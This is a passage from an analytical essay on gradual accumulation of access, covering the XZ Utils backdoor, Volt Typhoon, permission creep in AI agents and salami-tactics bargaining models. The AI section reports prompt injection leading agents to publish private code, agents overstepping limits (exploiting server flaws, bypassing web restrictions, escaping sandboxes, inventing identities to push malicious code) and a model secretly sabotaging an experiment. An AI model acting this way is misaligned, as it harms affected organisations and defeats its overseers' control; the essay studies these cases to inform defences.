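Jia Tan sent a first small patch, or proposed change, on 29 October 2021. Other harmless patches followed, and Collin began to accept them. In April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In May, an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained a related version of the program. Collin apologized for being slow and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

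The emails became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathized, then urged him to hand over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already", and he made the role official over the following months.

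| Date | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Membership of the project's group on GitHub, a site that hosts code |
| 30 November 2022 | Public listing as a maintainer, and a share of the address for bug reports |
| By 30 December 2022 | Commit rights, the power to change the code directly |
| 18 March 2023 | A first release of the software under Jia Tan's control |
| 19 January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

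Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, about 14 months after gaining commit rights, and published it the next day in version 5.6.0. A revised backdoor followed in version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Accounts with no other history then pressed Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the update.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, privately warned Debian and other Linux distributors about the backdoor on 28 March. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026) recounts that he had investigated because logging in to a test machine took about half a second too long, a delay that almost anyone else would have ignored. By then the backdoor was in test versions of Debian and Fedora, another Linux distribution. The operator remains unidentified.

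Researchers at the security company Kaspersky consider three explanations in Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*. A small team may have run the whole campaign, one person may have used several identities, or Jia Tan may have earned the position honestly and others may have taken advantage of it in early 2024. The malicious changes arrived outside the account's usual hours, which would fit a second person using it.

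The third explanation seems the least likely. The email addresses behind the 2022 complaints appear nowhere else on the internet, which suggests that someone created them to pressure Collin. An account named Hans Jansen contributed a change in June 2023 that the backdoor later relied on. The account then disappeared until March 2024, when it urged Debian to adopt the infected version. If these accounts were fake, someone was preparing the attack long before 2024.

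### Why the agencies expect sabotage

Volt Typhoon's purpose is harder to establish, because US agencies had to infer it from access that the group was holding in reserve. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, set out the reasoning in a February 2024 advisory, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, written with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and several partners. The US agencies judged with "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure in a future crisis or war.

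They relied partly on the choice of targets. The group had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with major US military bases. Some victims were small organizations that served larger ones or important locations.

The group also did very little once it had working passwords. It explored the network and then mostly went quiet, whereas a spy would normally keep copying documents. But it came back to check that its access still worked. At one victim, it probably stole the database of account passwords from three servers over four years, and at another it took the database twice in nine months. In one case it had reached a control system, which runs physical equipment, and could have moved to a second.

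Espionage remains possible, since a spy also needs current passwords and might want to know how a power grid works, but some of the targets would be odd choices for a spy. The electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, for example, serves two small towns. According to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025), the group entered the utility's network in February 2023, and the utility noticed shortly before Thanksgiving. The security company Dragos (2025), which helped remove the intruders, reports that they collected data on control systems and took no sensitive customer data. Ten months in such a network makes more sense as preparation for sabotage than as espionage.

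China publicly denies involvement. But Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that, at a secret meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. Most of the American delegation took the indirect remarks as a tacit admission.

### Has the campaign failed?

American officials have since claimed success against the group. In July 2025, Kristina Walter of the NSA told a conference that "they really failed" to stay hidden in US networks, according to The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. An FBI official said publicity had forced the group to pull back and abandon some of its methods.

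Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, disagreed in February 2026. He said the group was still very active and that there were compromised sites in the US and allied countries that "we will never find", according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the intruders, but he doubts many water utilities ever will.

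Dragos (2026) also reported that a group overlapping with Volt Typhoon spent part of 2025 studying what conditions would shut down industrial processes. This is stronger evidence of planned sabotage than anything in the 2024 advisory, because a group that only wanted intelligence would have less use for that knowledge. A separate group was breaking into utilities and handing the access to the first group.

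Dragos sells monitoring to utilities, so it benefits from alarm, just as officials benefit from describing their work as a success. But newer evidence favours Lee. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, October 2026) reports a finding by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecom company Lumen, that Volt Typhoon had been hiding its operations since late 2023 behind chains of hijacked devices that it could replace in less than two minutes. The group relied on them more heavily after the FBI disrupted an older network in early 2024.

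Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims and warns that its observations are not a complete count. The observations also do not show how many of these organizations had systems that Volt Typhoon could have shut down. They do suggest that exposure deprived Volt Typhoon of its old tools but did not end the campaign.

### What the access earned while it was idle

The XZ project benefited from Jia Tan's campaign until the last step. Kaspersky counted more than 500 patches from the account across several projects. The account also took over much of the work Collin was struggling to do, and it even seems to have fixed a real bug ten days after releasing the first backdoor.

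If this work took half of one person's time for 28 months, at a hypothetical salary of $100,000 a year, it cost the operator about $117,000. That cost might have discouraged someone from starting, but it was no deterrent by February 2024, because the operator could not get the money back by staying honest, as they could with a bond.

Volt Typhoon did nothing useful for the networks it entered, and every intrusion was a violation from the first day. A utility that noticed one could act at once, whereas Collin had no reason to object to a good patch. Jia Tan's campaign escaped the one-round condition because most of the individual patches were harmless, while Volt Typhoon escaped it because few of its victims were able to see the violations.

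If Chinese officials meant their remarks about Taiwan as a warning, Volt Typhoon's access was already useful as a threat before anyone used it for an attack. But making the threat also gives the victim a reason to search its networks.

Jia Tan's growing access was easier to track because each step in the table left a dated record. But recording a gain in a ledger also requires giving it a value, and the project had no obvious way to do that. Commit rights were worth very little within a hobby project, but potentially a great deal to someone who wanted to break into the computers that installed its software.

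### Access as an option

Gabbard (2026), the US director of national intelligence, testified to the Senate that China and other adversaries seek access to American networks partly to "create options for future disruption". Like the holder of a financial option, who can make a trade later but doesn't have to, an intruder with access to a network can wait to see whether a crisis makes sabotage worthwhile.

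The simplest way to estimate the value of access is to multiply the chance of using it by the gain from using it. If the chance of a crisis this year is 1 percent and sabotage during one would be worth $1 billion to the intruder, a year's access is worth $10 million.

But access can last for more than a year. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, propose a model that allows for this. They had in mind resources such as stockpiles of undisclosed software flaws, but the same reasoning works for access. Let A be the value of holding it, u the chance in any year that the stakes are high enough to use it, V the gain from using it, and δ the discount factor. Their formula, which SiliconANGLE (2014) reproduces in different symbols, is then

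A = u·(V + δ·S·A) + (1 − u)·δ·P·A.

S is stealth, the chance that the access survives being used. P is persistence, the chance that it survives a year in which the intruder leaves it alone. Sabotage usually gives an intruder away, so suppose S is zero. Then

A = u·V / (1 − δ·P·(1 − u)).

In this invented example, sabotage in a crisis is worth $1 billion, δ is 0.95, and unused access has an 80 percent chance of surviving each year.

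| Chance of a crisis each year | Value of the access |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4.2 million |
| 1% | $40 million |
| 5% | $180 million |
| 20% | $510 million |
| A crisis has begun | $1 billion |

The access becomes more than 120 times as valuable between the first row and the fourth, although the intruder has done nothing new. An overseer with a perfect record of the intruder's access would still get the price wrong without a good forecast of the crisis.

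The value also depends on persistence. With a 1 percent chance of a crisis each year, cutting P from 80 to 40 percent reduces the value from $40 million to $16 million, while raising P to 95 percent increases it to $94 million. This helps explain why Volt Typhoon kept stealing passwords from networks it had already entered and worked so hard to stay hidden.

In the model, an intruder should use the access now if the immediate gain is larger than δ·(P − S)·A, the value lost by doing so. An intruder who expects to lose the access soon should therefore settle for a smaller gain. This may have happened with XZ. In early 2024, developers of another Linux component were discussing a change that would apparently have defeated the backdoor, and Cox cites speculation by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that the attacker hurried because of it.

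Volt Typhoon has less reason to hurry. Sabotage could achieve little in peacetime and invite retaliation, so the immediate gain may be negative. If so, the group would be better off losing its access than using it before a conflict.

The largest uncertainty is V. A utility can estimate what an outage would cost its customers, but the intruder's gain may be completely different. US authorities think Volt Typhoon wants to slow a military mobilization. Access to one small utility may barely help with that, but access to hundreds of networks at once could help a lot. Valuing each intrusion separately and adding up the results could therefore badly underestimate what the whole campaign is worth to the intruder.

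### Nobody to ask for a bond

An intruder posts no bond because it never asks for permission to enter. A utility could demand collateral from its contractors and suppliers, but Volt Typhoon would still get in through a flaw in the utility's equipment without posting any.

Suppose a state had nevertheless agreed to pledge money against sabotage. If the pledge matched the value of access shown in the table, it would have to grow from $4.2 million to $1 billion as a crisis approached, and the state would have to pledge the most just when it had the strongest reason to refuse. Demanding the full $1 billion from the start would avoid this problem only if $1 billion were the right figure. A government that expected sabotage to decide a war over Taiwan might value the sabotage more than any sum it could post, in which case no bond would deter it.

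Defenders can instead make the access less valuable. Removing an intruder ends its access but doesn't erase what it has already learned, so after finding Volt Typhoon, Littleton also changed the layout of its network to make the stolen information less useful.

Such work is expensive for a small utility. Littleton got help through the American Public Power Association, which has awarded more than $14 million in government funding to 32 utilities for security projects, an average of about $440,000 each.

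### A deposit for volunteers

Collin chose to give Jia Tan commit rights, so unlike the utilities, he could in principle have demanded a deposit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the operator valued a working backdoor at $10 million and had an even chance of success. The campaign condition would then have required a deposit of $10 million. If the project could still have taken the deposit in half of the cases where the attack succeeded, $6.7 million would have been enough.

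Very few volunteers could post either sum, and even a much smaller deposit would be a burden. Someone who locks up $10,000 that could earn 5 percent gives up $500 a year. Someone who helps with five small projects would have to lock up $50,000, at $10,000 each. Volunteers earn no fee to cover these costs, so any deposit makes honest work a financial loss, the case that Gatta and colleagues call over-staking. Most volunteers would presumably leave.

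A deposit would also leave a less trustworthy pool of volunteers on average. Suppose 100 people are willing to help maintain projects like XZ, and one of them is an attacker. If a $10,000 deposit deters 80 of the 99 honest volunteers but not the attacker, the attacker becomes one of 20 volunteers. Collin was already short of help, which is why the pressure on him worked. With fewer volunteers, he would have depended on Jia Tan even more, and he might have taken the deposit as a sign of good faith, as Drift's contributors did.

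Slashing would also have been risky for honest maintainers, because sabotage can look like an ordinary mistake. On 28 February 2024, a small typing error in the XZ code disabled a security feature. Cox thinks Jia Tan planted it, but the records list Collin as the committer. He may have overlooked the error, or someone may have forged his name. A rule that slashed whoever committed a harmful change could therefore have taken the deposit of Collin, the attack's victim. Someone would also have had to hold the deposits and settle such disputes, which a project with one exhausted maintainer was in no position to do.

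Paying maintainers puts the cost on the companies that use their software and gives the maintainers a salary to lose, much as Becker and Stigler proposed for officials who might take bribes. Mastronardi points out that large companies already pay the engineers who write most of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, while many smaller components get no such support.

A salary would not deter a state-backed attacker any more than a deposit would, but a second paid maintainer could have relieved Collin and checked Jia Tan's changes before they were released. Instead, that check came only after the release. Freund had about a month to find the backdoor because Debian and Fedora put new software in test versions before most of their users receive it.

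## AI agents that accumulate permissions

Jia Tan sent patches for about 14 months before gaining the power to change XZ's code directly. An AI agent often gets comparable access on its first day, because whoever sets it up gives it a working login. It may keep that access long after the job that required it. Security specialists call this build-up of unneeded permissions privilege creep. Even if nobody plans it, it gives the agent a positional gain. Since computers keep lists of permissions, this gain might seem unusually easy to record and cover with a bond.

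### Three permissions and a route nobody approved

Suppose a small software company has an AI agent write its monthly release notes. The agent reads bug reports on a public website, reads the company's private code to see what has changed, and posts the notes on a public page. A manager approves a separate permission for each step, and nobody removes the permissions afterwards.

A week later, the manager asks the agent only to summarize new bug reports. A stranger has hidden an instruction in one of them, telling the agent to copy the private code to the public page. If the agent obeys, it uses only permissions the manager approved, even though the manager never meant to let a stranger publish the company's code.

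*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a reported attack of this kind on GitHub. A coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarize one project's open issues, but a common type of broad access token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach. A malicious instruction in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them.

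Splitting the work among several agents doesn't necessarily help. Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve another agent's access. If one agent reads the bug reports, another reads the code and a third posts the notes, each has a harmless list of permissions, but the stranger's instruction can still reach the code if the agents pass messages to one another.

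### Why permissions stay

Some agents act under a user's login and can do whatever the user can. Others have their own account with enough access for a whole role, and many ask for more as they work. Refusing a request holds up a task, whereas the risk of granting it is distant and usually small.

People therefore grant most requests. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 percent of permission prompts. The more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic has also loosened its own standards. By May 2026, it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

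Agents add to the problem by choosing more powerful tools than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30 percent of the time.

Withdrawing a permission seldom helps anyone finish a task, and it may break something that works. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that organizations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes" (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*).

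### Measuring what is left over

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of unneeded access. The first, exposure, is the number of permissions an agent could use but doesn't need at each step, summed over the whole job. The second is the number of permissions that remain when the job is over.

In the release-notes example, an agent that holds all three permissions throughout has two it doesn't need at each step, so its exposure is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it receives each permission when needed and keeps it, its exposure is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. In both cases, the agent still has three permissions at the end. If each permission expires after its step, the agent's exposure is zero and it has no permissions at the end.

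Yu and colleagues wrote 12 workflows of four to seven steps, covering storage, communication and cloud computing. They replayed each one under four permission policies, with and without an attack, for 96 replays in total.

| Permission policy | Average exposure | Average permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available in that field of work | 117.33 | 22.33 |
| Everything the task needs, from start to finish | 26 | 5.5 |
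| Added on demand and never removed | 13 | 5.5 |
| Expiring after each step | 0 | 0 |

These replays check that the measures work as intended. They involve no live agents, and most of the scores follow from arithmetic. A workflow with n steps, each needing a different permission, has an exposure of n(n − 1) if the agent holds every permission throughout, and half that if it receives permissions on demand. With equal numbers of four-, five-, six- and seven-step workflows, the averages are exactly 26 and 13. The score of zero also follows from the setup, because Yu and colleagues told the system exactly which permission each step required, which a real system would have to work out for itself.

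Granting permissions on demand halves the exposure, but only because agents no longer hold access before they first use it. Privilege creep proper is the access they keep after its last use, and this contributes 13 to the exposure under both policies. A company that makes its agents ask for each permission therefore hasn't reduced privilege creep, though it may think it has dealt with the problem.

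Yu and colleagues also tested a small live model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated email task. In all 12 runs with an attack, the model followed a planted instruction and tried to send a second message to an outsider. The message went out in the nine runs where the permission to send persisted, and the system blocked it in the three where the permission had expired. This test of one model, one task and one attack shows that expiry can contain a misled agent, but not how often it would.

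### How common excess permissions are

Excess permissions were normal before AI agents became widespread. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which accounts used only 1 percent of their cloud permissions, and a 2022 study that found excess permissions in 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Neither figure measures the damage the excess could have done.

Recent surveys suggest that companies are treating AI agents in much the same way. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the vendor Cequence Security. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94 percent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7 percent gave agents the minimum access for their work. About 30 percent of agent pilots had been paused or ended,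 and many of those agents still had working credentials.

Zorz describes a larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70 percent of whom let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Eighty-four percent said they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49 percent could audit everything an agent does.

These are self-reports, and respondents can't count incidents they never noticed. The 65 percent who had seen an agent act outside its intended scope may include many trivial cases, since only 29 percent reported a measurable effect on their organization. With 202 respondents, sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points. Cequence has a commercial interest in alarming results, as does Illumio, whose executive comments on the larger survey. But that interest doesn't easily explain why so many respondents expressed confidence in controls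 they also said they lacked.

### Neglect, overreach and positioning

Leftover permissions usually remain because someone neglected to remove them. In overreach, the agent itself exceeds a limit to finish its current task. An agent that gathers access for a later move is positioning itself, and only this would make it a patient defector.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) provides good evidence of overreach. It describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

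Anthropic has also tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

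Later that month, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) gave a fuller account of Anthropic's sandbox testing. The models receive routine tasks that something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent, compared with 25.8 percent for Mythos 5, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. These percentages are probably lower than Pogorelec's because they count only use without reasonable authorization. The newer models have clearly improved, although they still often reach outside the sandbox.

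Overreach and neglect can also combine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had given it access by mistake.

None of this behaviour looks like preparation for a later move. In its safety report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model's unauthorized actions served the user's task, not any goal of the model's own, and that monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as those four. But Anthropic began that search by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that kept permissions inside a company's own systems.

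The closest thing to positioning occurred when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5. The model took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that the model tried to add malicious code to a GitHub project and invented identities to persuade the developers to accept it. This resembles the pressure campaign against Lasse Collin, but the model was trying to solve the security challenge it had been given.

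Models sometimes turn their access against the people they work for. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Most other models never sabotaged it secretly. The researchers gave Gemini broad permissions and a fictional two-month record of good work, so the simulation didn't test whether it would accumulate access in order to commit sabotage.

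The evidence therefore shows a great deal of neglect and some overreach, but no confirmed case of an agent positioning itself for a later move of its own. That is only mildly reassuring, because an agent can keep a leftover permission without doing anything suspicious, so one that is waiting to use it looks the same as one that hasn't noticed it. Test results may not settle the matter either. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

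Neglect could also help an agent that starts out with no plan to defect, because it will already have the access if it later has a reason to.

### What a count can and cannot price

A company could in principle count each agent's permissions before anything goes wrong and raise the agent's bond as the count grows. Many companies would first have to find their agents, since 47 percent of the respondents in the Cequence survey had no reliable inventory of them.

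Even a perfect count of an agent's permissions is a poor measure of what they are worth together. Suppose the private code in the release-notes example would be worth $500,000 to a thief. The stranger who wrote the false bug report gains nothing from an agent that can read the code but can't send it anywhere, or from one that can post publicly but has nothing secret to post. An agent that can read the stranger's report, read the code and post publicly is worth up to $500,000 to the stranger, while a bond of $1,000 per permission would total $3,000.

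The company can't fix this by giving each permission its own price, because the value appears only when the agent gets the last of the three, whichever that is. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. An agent with 22 permissions, about the number left over under the broadest policy in CreepScope, has 231 pairs and more than four million combinations of two or more. The value can also change while the permissions stay the same, as Volt Typhoon's access would become more valuable in a crisis.

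Parkinson and colleagues propose a price that takes combinations into account. They suggest giving a permission to read a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. An agent pays for its permissions by the minute out of a limited budget, at a rate of

cost per minute = (sum of the weights) / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent has already assembled. (Repeated requests cost extra.) Here, the forbidden combination is strangers' text, private data and a way to send information out. Permission to read bug reports costs 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to read the code raises the cost to 2 / (1 − 2/3) = 6. The system then refuses permission to post, whatever the agent has left in its budget.

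This makes the second permission three times as expensive as the first, although both only allow reading. Collecting permissions one at a time also costs at least as much per minute as requesting them together, so small steps don't help the agent. But the units are arbitrary, and Parkinson and colleagues say that the price doesn't estimate a loss. The price therefore can't be used to convert a list of permissions into a bond in dollars. Someone also has to identify the forbidden combinations in advance. Formal measures of power, which are meant to value everything an agent could achieve from its position, are far from usable on a company's accounts.

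Counting an agent's permissions is more useful for encouraging their removal. If the agent's supplier had to pay a small daily charge for every permission the agent held but didn't use, the supplier would have a reason to give up the unused ones, even if nobody knew what they were worth to a thief.

### A larger bond or a shorter permission

If a single theft is worth $500,000 and there is a 50 percent chance of catching it and taking the whole bond, the one-round condition requires a bond of $1 million. At 5 percent, locking up that money costs $50,000 a year.

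The bond might also deter the wrong party, since the stranger who hid the instruction posts no bond. An outside supplier that posts a bond for its agent at least has a reason to clean up the agent's permissions. But a company that runs its own agent already bears the loss if its code leaks, so a bond would give it little extra reason to do the same.

If permissions expire, the agent that summarizes bug reports a week later can no longer read the code or post anything. An instruction to post the code then fails no matter who wrote it or what the code is worth. The company doesn't need to estimate the final payoff or work out whether the agent meant any harm.

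However, an agent can remember what it has read. In the original release-notes job, the agent reads the bug reports, then the code, and posts the notes. Even if every permission expires on time and exposure is zero, it can still paste the code into the notes. Parkinson and colleagues therefore record what an agent reads during a session and refuse permission to post publicly once the session has combined strangers' text with private data. The company would then need someone to approve the notes, or a trusted process that passes only safe information to a fresh session. With long-term memory, an instruction can also outlast the session. Chu (2026) warns in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a planted document may influence an unrelated session weeks later, and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions.

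Narrow permissions also interrupt honest work. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a program that predicts from a task description which permissions an agent will need. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9 percent of the excess access, weighted by risk. Adding the program's prediction for each task raised this to 84.4 percent. But the agent lost at least one permission it needed in about 21 percent of the 100 test tasks, more than twice the limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. The tasks came from a fictional company, so error rates in a real one could be quite different.

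Suppose the software company's agent does 1,000 tasks a year and a person has to step in for 210 of them. At five minutes each and $60 an hour, these interruptions cost $1,050 a year, about a fiftieth of the cost of the bond. They would cost more if they held up urgent work, and they would protect the company less if people approved the extra requests as readily as Claude Code's users did.

Some permissions can't expire after each task because the agent needs them all the time. Even a few seconds of access can be enough for a leak. If misuse of a permission can't be undone, Parkinson and colleagues recommend that a person approve each use or that the system forbid it altogether. A bond makes more sense when the permission is permanent and the harm from misusing it has a known limit. For example, if an outside supplier's agent can pay invoices of up to $10,000 in total before someone checks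 the accounts, the company knows the largest possible theft when it sets the bond.

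## Salami tactics between states

Salami tactics are the practice of taking a large prize in slices that are each too small to be worth resisting. The economist Thomas Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, was sure that a child invented them. He describes a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which isn't really going in. Then he stands up, and no more of him is in the water than before. He wades a little deeper whenever his parents hesitate, and before long they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

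States use salami tactics at borders. Schelling observes that no country is likely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its frontier. A promise to fight doesn't apply below some threshold, and usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. A rival can test it with an incident that could pass for an accident, and continue if nobody objects.

A threat of war works somewhat like a bond, since an attacker would lose a great deal if the defender carried it out. But a defender who goes to war also loses a great deal, while an overseer who seizes a bond loses very little. The attacker knows that a war over one village would harm the defender more than losing the village would.

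### Giving up land that is also power

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) shows that a defender may give up everything in this way even if it can see exactly where the concessions lead. In the model, two states divide a territory. Each year, the challenger seizes as much as it likes, and the defender either accepts the new border or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory for good. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much it held before the latest seizure, because the challenger needs time to turn new land into military strength.

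Let x₀ be the challenger's share before the seizure and x its share afterwards. Let p(x) be its chance of winning a war when its established share is x, c the cost of war to the defender, and δ the discount factor. If the whole territory is worth 1 a year, fighting now is worth the following to the defender:

(1 − p(x₀)) / (1 − δ) − c.

Accepting the seizure is worth

(1 − x) + δ·[(1 − p(x)) / (1 − δ) − c],

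which is a year's use of the remaining land plus the value of fighting next year at worse odds. The defender may prefer to concede again next year, but the challenger will take enough to make that no better than fighting. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the largest slice that the defender will accept is

c·(1 − δ)².

Suppose the two states start with half each, δ is 0.9, and a war lowers the defender's payoff by 1, as much as the whole territory yields in a year. Fighting is worth 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4. Giving up 1 percent of the territory is worth 0.49 + 0.9 × 3.9, which is also 4. Giving up 2 percent is worth only 3.9, so the defender would fight. The challenger therefore takes 1 percent this year and another 1 percent the next.

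After forty years, the defender has 10 percent left. Fighting is now worth 0.1/0.1 − 1 = 0, so it surrenders the rest. (Fearon's formula keeps slicing to the end, but only because it charges the defender for a war that a state never has to fight once it has surrendered.)

Both sides in this model know the odds, the costs and each other's patience, and neither deceives the other. The defender can foresee in the first year that it will lose everything, but it accepts this because the good years come first. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a loss forty years away counts for about 1.5 percent of its full value.

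A more patient defender gives up less. If δ is 0.99, the slice shrinks to 0.01 percent. Patience helps the defender here, though it often makes a defector harder to deter.

The outcome also depends on how much military strength the land provides. In the same example, Fearon's formulas give these results.

| Extra chance of winning from 1 percent of the territory | What the challenger takes |
|---|---|
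| None | 10 percent at once, then nothing more |
| 0.5 percentage points | Ever smaller slices, approaching a 70 percent share |
| 1 point | 1 percent a year until the defender surrenders |
| 1.5 points | 0.7 percent in the first year, then ever larger slices until the defender surrenders |

If land brings no military strength, the defender loses more in the first year but gives up nothing after that. The challenger can keep slicing only because each slice also improves its position. The results also assume that only the challenger makes demands. If a state's chance of winning equals its share, a different way of bargaining could leave the defender much better off.

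### When a small concession brings war

If power changes gradually with territory, as assumed so far, the challenger can always find a slice small enough for the defender to accept. Fearon finds that war can break out if power jumps instead.

Suppose a river divides the territory in half, and a state that crosses it is certain to conquer the rest. The challenger has the better army and a 70 percent chance of winning a war from its own bank. War reduces each side's payoff by 1. The challenger gets 0.5/0.1 = 5 from leaving the border alone and 0.7/0.1 − 1 = 6 from a war, so it demands more land. The defender fights, because it gets 0.3/0.1 − 1 = 2 from a war and at most 0.5 from giving up even a small part of its own bank, since it would then keep about half the territory for one more year and lose everything after that.

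Both sides would have done better if the challenger had taken 65 percent and stopped, which would be worth 6.5 to the challenger and 3.5 to the defender. But once across the river, the challenger could take the rest without a fight, and no promise it makes changes that. In principle, a bond would solve this problem. Taking the last 35 percent would gain the challenger 3.5, so a deposit worth at least that much would make its promise to stop believable. Someone whom neither state could overrule would have to hold the deposit.

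Fearon's example of strategic territory is the Golan Heights, and Ukraine may offer another. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) describes the fighting around Dobropillia, a small town vital to the defence of the whole Donbas region. *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* (Zoria, 2026) reports that President Zelensky is ready to freeze the war along the current front line, while Russia wants about 6,000 square kilometres more. If that land includes places like Dobropillia, giving it up could weaken Ukraine far more than the size of the land suggests.

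### Learning from what a rival accepts

A slice can also be valuable for what it reveals about the other side. *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski, 2023) models a proposer who makes a demand in every period. The receiver either meets it or breaks off relations for good, and only she knows how much a break would hurt her. If she accepts a poor offer, the proposer learns that a break would hurt her at least as much as the offer does, so it seems obvious that he should ask for more.

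Gieczewski starts from a 2016 result by the economist Jean Tirole, who showed that this isn't so. Suppose the receiver would lose between 5 and 15 per period by breaking off, with every amount equally likely. The proposer does best by demanding 7.5, which the receiver will accept three times out of four. If she accepts, he knows that she would lose at least 7.5 by breaking off. Raising the demand to 8 would now give him a 93 percent chance of gaining 0.5, worth 0.47 on average, and a 7 percent chance of losing 7.5, a loss of 0.50 on average. He faced the same trade-off when he chose 7.5, so he keeps the demand there.

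Gieczewski adds small, temporary changes in the receiver's circumstances, such as political trouble at home, which the proposer can't see when he makes his demand. A slightly larger demand drives her away only if she was already close to her limit and is having an unusually bad year. Halving the increase halves the proposer's gain but cuts the risk to about a quarter, so some increase is always small enough to be worth the risk. He keeps raising his demands, sometimes slowly and sometimes in large jumps, until she breaks off.

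This result holds for a receiver who thinks only about the present and, under further conditions, for one who looks ahead. But if she is at least as patient as the proposer, and he can commit to his future demands, he does better to stop before he is certain to drive her away. Otherwise she might leave early because of the demands she expects later.

In Fearon's model, the defender grows weaker and finally surrenders, while the receiver in Gieczewski's model stays as strong as ever and eventually fights. A challenger that has taken many slices without a fight may therefore be close to complete victory or close to a war.

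### Florida, Georgia and Crimea

*Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at a rival's expense without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change that one state makes without the other's consent, and the other must then accept it or try to reverse it. Maass cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by threats.

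In Maass's model, the defender accepts a seizure if

r > v·(i + x),

where r is the cost of retaliating, v the chance that retaliation reverses the seizure, i the loss from this slice, and x the further losses the defender expects if it does nothing. Suppose a slice costs the defender 1, it fears losing another 9, and retaliation has a 30 percent chance of working. Retaliating then saves it 3 on average. If retaliation costs 5, the defender should accept the loss, even though it expects more to follow.

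Maass identifies five conditions that make salami tactics attractive. Retaliation would be a heavy burden, it would probably fail to reverse the seizure, the seizure itself requires little from the challenger, the challenger can calm the defender's fear of further losses, and the challenger expects further gains.

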